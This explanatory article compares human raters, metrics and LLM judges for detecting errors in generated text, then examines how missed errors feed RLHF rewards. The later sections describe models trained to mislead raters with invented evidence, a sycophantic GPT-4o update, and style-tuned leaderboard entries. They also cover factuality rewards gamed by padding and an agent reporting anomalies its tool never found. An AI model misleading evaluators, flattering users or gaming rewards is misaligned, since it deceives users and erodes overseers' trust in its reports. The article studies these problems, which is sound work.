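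Experts also differ in how strictly they rate. In the Chinese set, the strictest professional gave an average error score of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50, a wider gap than between the best and worst machine systems (5.03 and 5.85). This had little effect on the ranking because each professional judged all ten translations of the same documents, so a rater's strictness applied to every system.

Translation researchers changed their methods after this study. In 2021 the WMT organizers began testing metrics against expert error marks, and in 2024 they adopted a shorter procedure for their main contest, in which raters highlight errors and then score the segment from 0 to 100. Developers also train newer metrics on error marks instead of on crowd scores alone, so the older numbers above are weak evidence of how good current metrics are.

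### What slot matching gets wrong

In data-to-text generation, a script is often the closest thing to an expert's list of errors. For *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, Juraj Juraska and Marilyn Walker spent dozens of hours on a slot-matching script, which they call a slot aligner. Two annotators checked every error it reported in three models' descriptions of subjects including video games, restaurants and travel services, and found that 95% to 100% of these errors were real.

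High precision doesn't show how many errors the aligner missed, so Juraska and Walker also annotated samples of outputs for all errors. On the largest dataset, the slot error rate was 1.19% according to the aligner and 1.35% (±0.91 percentage points) in the annotated sample. The two agree well, but if the true rate were at the top of that range, the aligner would have found only about half of the errors.

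The aligner made mistakes with negation. For a record listing a Linux version of a game, a system generated "Are you generally not fond of Linux games?", and the aligner treated the "not" as a wrong value. It also rejected a sentence that wished a game were available on Steam, an online shop, although this correctly implies that it isn't.

Neither the aligner nor the script from the restaurant contest can catch an addition that no slot covers. For example, the script missed the words "with full service", which had no basis in the record. It also wrongly marked "family-friendly" as omitted from a text that said "for all the family". Raters who fail the first text and pass the second are right to disagree with the script.

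### The entailment metric in disputed cases

The entailment metric in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* needs no list of phrases, so it can recognize "for all the family" and flag "with full service". On the restaurant contest's outputs, it agreed with the script 93% of the time on whether a text was faulty. Dušek and Kasner then read 100 cases where the two disagreed. The metric was right in 45 and the script in 34. In most of the rest, both were wrong or the answer was unclear.

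Many of these 45 cases are better evidence that the script is flawed than that the metric is good, and none of them is evidence about human raters. To compare the metric with human ratings, Dušek and Kasner used WebNLG, a dataset of short texts about facts from an encyclopedia. Crowd workers had rated each text as incorrect (1), medium (2) or correct (3), and Dušek and Kasner counted a text as correct if its average rating was at least 2.5. They examined 100 cases where the metric disagreed with these labels, and judged the crowd right in 51 and the metric right in 42.

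Some of the wrong human labels came from the rating cut-off rather than from the raters. The sentence "1 decembrie 1918 university is in the state of alba" matches its record, but its average rating was 2.33, so it counted as an error. Raters also tended to mark down clumsy but accurate texts, which probably explains some of the other wrong labels, since 14 of the 100 sentences were clumsy or badly organized.

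The metric made a different kind of mistake. When the record listed a restaurant as not family-friendly, it labelled "adult only" as an invented fact, because "adult only" doesn't strictly follow from "not family-friendly". Its results also depend on how it words each fact as a short sentence. For a book called Aenir, it produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", and then labelled the correct output, that Aenir was written in English, as a hallucination.

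The metric and the crowd agreed on a little over 75% of the WebNLG texts. If they were right whenever they agreed, the crowd was right about 88% of the time and the metric about 86%, which makes them almost equally reliable. Both figures may be too high, since the crowd and the metric may have missed some of the same errors.

The number of facts made as little difference to the metric on the restaurant texts as on WebNLG. Its correlation with the metric's disagreements with the script was −0.08. Dušek and Kasner describe this tiny effect as a very slight drop in performance, although a negative correlation with errors would be a slight improvement. The metric checks each fact separately for omissions, so a long list can't make it skip the last few, as a tired person might. Its check for additions takes all the facts at once, and nobody has shown that it would stay accurate on a long report.

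### Reading the same disagreements again

Dušek and Kasner had built the metric they were judging and had worked without written instructions. For *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation*, Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues (2022) had Dušek and Kasner judge the same 200 disagreements again, along with two new evaluators.

| Evaluators | Restaurants: metric right | Restaurants: script right | WebNLG: metric right | WebNLG: crowd right |
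|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdicts | 45 | 34 | 42 | 51 |
| Original pair, repeated | 48 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| New pair | 44 | 41 | 35 | 59 |

The totals for the restaurant texts changed little on repetition, and the new pair's total of 44 gives little sign that Dušek and Kasner had favoured their own metric. On WebNLG, Huidrom and colleagues regard the crowd's slight lead as confirmed, but it disappeared in the original pair's second attempt.

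The verdicts on individual texts were much less stable than the totals. The original pair's second set of verdicts matched their first for 81% of the restaurant texts but only 50% of the WebNLG texts. Nobody had recorded who judged which text the first time, so some of these comparisons are between one person's verdict and the other's. Even so, 50% agreement is poor for people who designed the task. Across all three sets of verdicts, chance-corrected agreement was 0.67 for the restaurant texts and 0.27 for the WebNLG texts.

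A single reader can settle most disputes about whether a restaurant description mentions the price, but not about whether a clumsy encyclopedia sentence should count as accurate. Huidrom and colleagues think written rules and practice would have helped.

### LLM judges that report more errors than people do

An LLM judge can handle paraphrases and unlisted additions, and recent judges do well when they check one fact at a time. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors labelled medical facts and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested language models as judges on 129 of these facts in one task and 119 in another. The best judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.87, averaged over the possible labels. It still made a fair number of mistakes, even with a narrow question and carefully checked labels.

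On longer material, automatic judges often report more errors than people do. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) tested one such judge on 225 records of AI agents working on industrial equipment. Each record lists the agents' reasoning, their actions and the results. In one, a tool for finding anomalies in a cooling system returned nothing, but the last agent still reported anomalies. The judge flagged 79.1% of the records, while human reviewers who hadn't seen its verdicts flagged 68.3%.

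The totals don't show how often the judge and the human raters disagreed. The published figures imply that the judge flagged 36 of the 71 records that people had passed, about half. It also passed 12 records that people had flagged. Flagging every record would have given an F1 score of 0.81, not far below the judge's 0.86.

The judge was particularly poor at detecting errors that require comparing distant steps. In the 141 records that both people and the judge flagged, people found 19 cases of faulty logic, and the judge identified 4 of them. People and the judge listed exactly the same types of error in only 58% of these records. A study that compared only yes/no verdicts would have counted all 141 as successes.

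Badave and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, so each of the 36 extra flags counts as an error by the judge. But if all 36 flags were right, the reviewers would have missed 36 of 189 faulty records, or 19%, which is lower than the miss rates found in several rechecks of annotators' work. Nobody adjudicated the 36 records, so the judge may have been too strict, the reviewers too lenient, or both.

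Cecil and Freedman did adjudicate, and compared with the adjudicators, GPT-5 reported too few errors. It had seemed to flag far too much when judged against the first annotators' unanimous labels, with a precision of 2%. But in the 834 medical sections that went to adjudication, the medical experts cleared only 62 that GPT-5 had flagged and found errors in 173 that it had passed. The fact-checkers cleared 78 and found errors in 115. Most of these sections were already in dispute, so the counts don't describe GPT-5's performance on ordinary text.

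### When a false alarm is a real error

Suppose a metric flags a text that raters passed. Whether the metric is probably right depends on how common errors are and how often each side makes mistakes. Let p be the share of texts with an error, r the recall and f the share of correct texts that someone wrongly flags, with the letter m for the metric and h for the human raters. If the two sides err independently, the chance that the flag is correct is

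p · r_m · (1 − r_h) / [p · r_m · (1 − r_h) + (1 − p) · f_m · (1 − f_h)]

The first product is the share of texts where the metric caught an error that the raters missed. The second is the share where the metric raised a false alarm and the raters correctly passed the text. Here are the results for a metric that finds 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct texts, and raters who wrongly flag 5%:

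| Texts with an error | Raters' recall | Chance that the metric is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 56% |
| 20% | 85% | 24% |
| 2% | 40% | 9% |
| 2% | 85% | 3% |

The metric and its settings are the same in every row. When raters are inattentive, most of the metric's apparent false alarms are real errors if the system is poor, but nearly all are false if the system is good. A developer who has learned to trust a metric on one system shouldn't assume that it will be right when it disagrees with raters about the next.

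If the raters and the metric share blind spots, fewer of the metric's extra flags will be correct than the table suggests.

### Settling a disagreement

A researcher who wants to know which side to believe can proceed as follows:

1. Check that the raters and the metric had the same task. If only one of them was supposed to count omissions, set those cases aside before comparing.
2. Read the outputs where the scores differ most, in both directions. Chuklin and colleagues found their faulty French outputs by looking at low BLEURT scores, but they printed no cases where BLEURT was high and the raters were harsh.
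3. Draw random samples for adjudication from all four combinations of verdicts, including texts that both sides passed. Extreme cases are good for finding out what goes wrong, but they exaggerate how often it does.
4. Give each sampled text to two people who don't know which side flagged it. They need the source data, a list of slots and written rules for doubtful wording. They should record whether there is an error and, separately, whether it matters to the reader.
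5. Use the samples to estimate the true error rate and each side's recall.

Suppose raters and a metric each judge 1,000 outputs, and adjudicators check 220 of them:

| Raters | Metric | Outputs | Checked | Real errors in the sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Flag | 120 | 40 | 24 | 72 |
| Flag | Pass | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Flag | Flag | 40 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Pass | Pass | 800 | 100 | 2 | 16 |

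The raters reported errors in 8% of outputs and the metric in 16%. After adjudication, the estimated total was 136 errors, or 13.6%. The raters caught 48 of these (35%) and the metric caught 110 (81%). The metric's error rate was closer to the adjudicated estimate, but 50 of its 160 flags were wrong, so replacing the human score with the metric's would also be a mistake.

The last row is the least certain because it rests on two errors in a sample of 100. The true number among the 800 outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 56. If that range is too wide, having the adjudicators check more texts from this row would help more than getting a third opinion on the disputed ones.

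The published results should include the raters' score, the metric's score and the adjudicated estimate, along with the rule for omissions and how often the adjudicators agreed. If only the adjudicated estimate appears, nobody can compare the system with older systems that have only a human score or only a metric score.

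## What happens when these ratings are used to train and rank models

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to test them. If raters miss an error in a test, that model's score is too high. The next model can learn that such errors aren't penalized if raters miss them in its training data.

### From a missed error to a reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

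1. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the gap between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

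score gap = ln(share of wins / share of losses)

An error that raters tolerate has the same effect here as one they miss, because neither changes their choice.

Suppose raters compare two answers about when the Copper Kettle opened. They notice a wrong date 20% of the time and then always choose the other answer. When they notice no error, they choose a confident answer over a hesitant one 70% of the time, and choose at random if the tone is the same.

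| Comparison | Result | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong, same tone | The right answer wins 60% | 0.41 |
| Confident against hesitant, both right | The confident answer wins 70% | 0.85 |
| Confident and wrong against hesitant and right | The wrong answer wins 56% | 0.24 |

Sounding confident adds about twice as much to an answer's score as being right does. A single score per answer can't reproduce all three gaps exactly, but any compromise ranks the confident wrong answer above the hesitant right one. This order reverses only if raters catch more than about 29% of the errors.

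Answers that are both confident and right still get the highest ratings, so training doesn't push a model toward a wrong date when it can give the right one. The ratings do harm when it can't, because these raters score a confident guess above a hesitant answer on average, even if the guess is always wrong. If raters caught 85% of errors, roughly the share the basketball annotators caught, guessing would raise the expected rating only when the guess had about a 70% or greater chance of being right.

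Training also changes which errors are left. Suppose a model makes 30 obvious errors, of which raters catch 80%, and 30 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. The raters' recall, the share of all errors they catch, is 27/60, or 45%. If training removes 24 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, recall falls to about 22%. The model now makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are subtle. A fall in recall therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to mislead raters.

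### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured accuracy and human approval before and after training. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading:** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters, 35 experienced readers, had the passage and three minutes.
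- **Programming:** The model wrote a program. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

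Training barely changed accuracy, but it raised approval in all three setups. The last two columns show how often raters accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setup | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
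| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the model was trained with the specific reward, 58.5% of the raters' verdicts on its reading answers were wrong, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The raters probably missed these errors rather than tolerated them. They only had to judge whether the answer was right, and in the reading task they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They also didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. Readers still used the full three minutes, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

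The trained model's false arguments were more consistent than the original model's, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on their tests.

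### A flaw in the training setup

A later check of the study's code casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have produced these results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, found that the code cut the passages to a few hundred words. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made about 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the passage. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so a persuasive argument was almost the only way to score higher.

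Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original decline.

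*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate raters who have no time to check it. The second point has some merit, since a rater who doesn't read the passage can judge only the argument. But simulating such raters doesn't explain why the language model also lacked the passage.

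Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and didn't rerun the human ratings. The programming setup had milder problems. Its code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

The human results still show that people who have the evidence and a few minutes to read it can accept most of a model's wrong answers. It is much less certain how often standard training makes models that persuasive.

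### Copying a confident style

A model can also gain raters' approval without becoming more accurate, by imitating a model that raters prefer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

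The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Before copying | After copying general conversations | After copying factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training the models on general conversations taught them to sound like ChatGPT but didn't give them its knowledge. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One answer about machine learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an introduction, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong.

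The high ratings were partly deserved, because the copies did follow instructions better. The fall in test scores may overstate the loss of knowledge, since the test counts exact matches and a model trained to chat may give the right fact in a form that doesn't match. Nobody counted errors in the answers that the crowd workers rated, so the study shows a gap between ratings and test scores, but not what share of errors the raters caught. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trend as the crowd workers' ratings, which suggests that replacing the raters with an LLM judge would not have exposed the problem.

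Both studies used models far less capable than current ones. More recent evidence comes from public leaderboards, developers, and attempts to reward accuracy directly.

### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Public leaderboards turn users' votes into a rating for each model. Since voters tend to favour long, well-formatted answers, some sites now estimate how much these features help and subtract their effect. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the calculation works roughly like this:

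chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

d = strength of A − strength of B + effect of style × difference in style

The style term covers length, headings, bold text and lists, and length had the largest effect. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Arena, as the site is now called, later adjusted for emojis and emotional tone as well, as described in *Sentiment Control*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. But an adjustment that suits one kind of question may not suit another. Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for web-search answers in August 2025 because style had a different effect there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

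The largest recent test, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 127,000 votes on 116 models, collected through Compar:IA, a French government site. Answers were more likely to win if they were longer, used bold text or had a more varied vocabulary. Adjusting for these and other features moved 36 models at least ten places in the ranking. The model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, dropped 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

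The adjusted ranking did not track ability any better than the raw one. Among 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of test performance. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting alone and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be chance. Better models may also organize their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some of their real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

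Adjusting the ratings may also leave much of their correlation with answer length in place. In *RSI Arena* (2026), an adjustment narrowed the spread of ten models' ratings from 365 to 208 points, but the correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, a drop too small to mean much with ten models.

Even a perfect adjustment for style couldn't reveal errors that voters never noticed. Suppose two models write in the same style, but one has an error in 10% of its answers and the other in 5%. If voters catch 20% of errors, choose the other answer when they catch one, and otherwise choose at random, the more accurate model would win 50.5% of the votes, a lead of less than 4 Elo points. If voters caught every error, it would win 52.5%.

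Developers have a reason to tune models for votes. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customized for human preference, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena then tightened its policy. In October 2026, it added an index of failures in AI agents' work, including false attribution and what it calls deceptive completion.

### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

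OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings contributed to a flawed update of its own model, GPT-4o. The update, released in April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other tests looked good and users in a trial liked the model, so the company released it.

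The account shows that OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its experts' doubts. Because it is about flattery, it doesn't show that the update made more factual errors or that users missed them. It also shows that OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress and rarely to stop a release. The company promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release.

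The users who press these buttons are customers, and many may never check a fact. Paid raters with instructions and a source text could give better feedback, so the episode is only indirect evidence about RLHF with trained annotators.

### Rewards that check the facts

If raters miss errors, developers can have a program check the facts and use the result as the reward. But a model can exploit gaps in the program's checks, just as it can exploit gaps in human ratings.

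Rewarding only the share of true claims favours short answers, because one safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. Adding a reward for the number of true claims encourages models to pad their answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

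They therefore combined three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · J

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web searches support. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and overall quality. Averaged over six sets of questions, training with this reward cut the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points. The answers also contained 23% more supported claims, and the judge rated them no less helpful.

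*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also rewards factual accuracy in a model's reasoning. The reward is the score for a correct final answer plus the average result of fact-checking each reasoning step.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) independently repeated five such methods, including the one with three terms, but none reproduced in full. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method gave no substantial improvement over the untrained model.

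This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' result, because Amatya and colleagues trained that method with only about a tenth of the original budget. But they did find a weakness in its reward. Suppose an answer about the Copper Kettle makes five claims, four of them true. The reward's first term is then 4/6, or 0.67. Adding ten true but irrelevant facts about Italian cooking raises it to 14/16, or 0.88. The quality term should discourage this, but it had little influence in their tests.

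The model trained with this reward padded 36% of its biographies with such facts, the lowest share among the methods that produced long answers. So although the reward permits padding, there is little sign that the training caused it.

Another method, FLAME, trains a model to prefer whichever of two answers to a factual question has the larger share of supported facts. A replication at FLAME's original, larger scale did reproduce its gain in accuracy. But an LLM judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of an ordinarily trained model only 37.7% of the time, against the published 51.2%. Human raters who reward style could easily make the same choice.

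The fact checkers make mistakes too. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on its verdicts would lose reward for many true statements. Counting supported claims also doesn't show whether the answer contains the facts the user needs, so a booking confirmation that omits the city could still get full marks for precision.

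### Cases where training or better checking helped

Human preferences can still improve accuracy. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the reward model, trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, helped raise accuracy from 49% to 72% once both models had the passage. The raw French votes also tracked ability fairly well. People who miss many individual errors can therefore still provide useful information about which model is better.

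Raters also do better when they have a way to test an answer. Before training, the students who could run programs accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs, while the readers accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. However, the tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, and the students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs once training had favoured programs that pass simple tests. A faulty program would be less likely to pass harder tests. Language models that suggest criticisms can also help raters find more flaws, if the raters check the suggestions.

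When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of raters' approval, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Most tasks have no answer key, but a developer can have experts check a random sample of outputs from before and after training. If raters' approval rises much more than the number of answers the experts find correct, the model is learning to satisfy the raters, and the developer should change the reward before training further.
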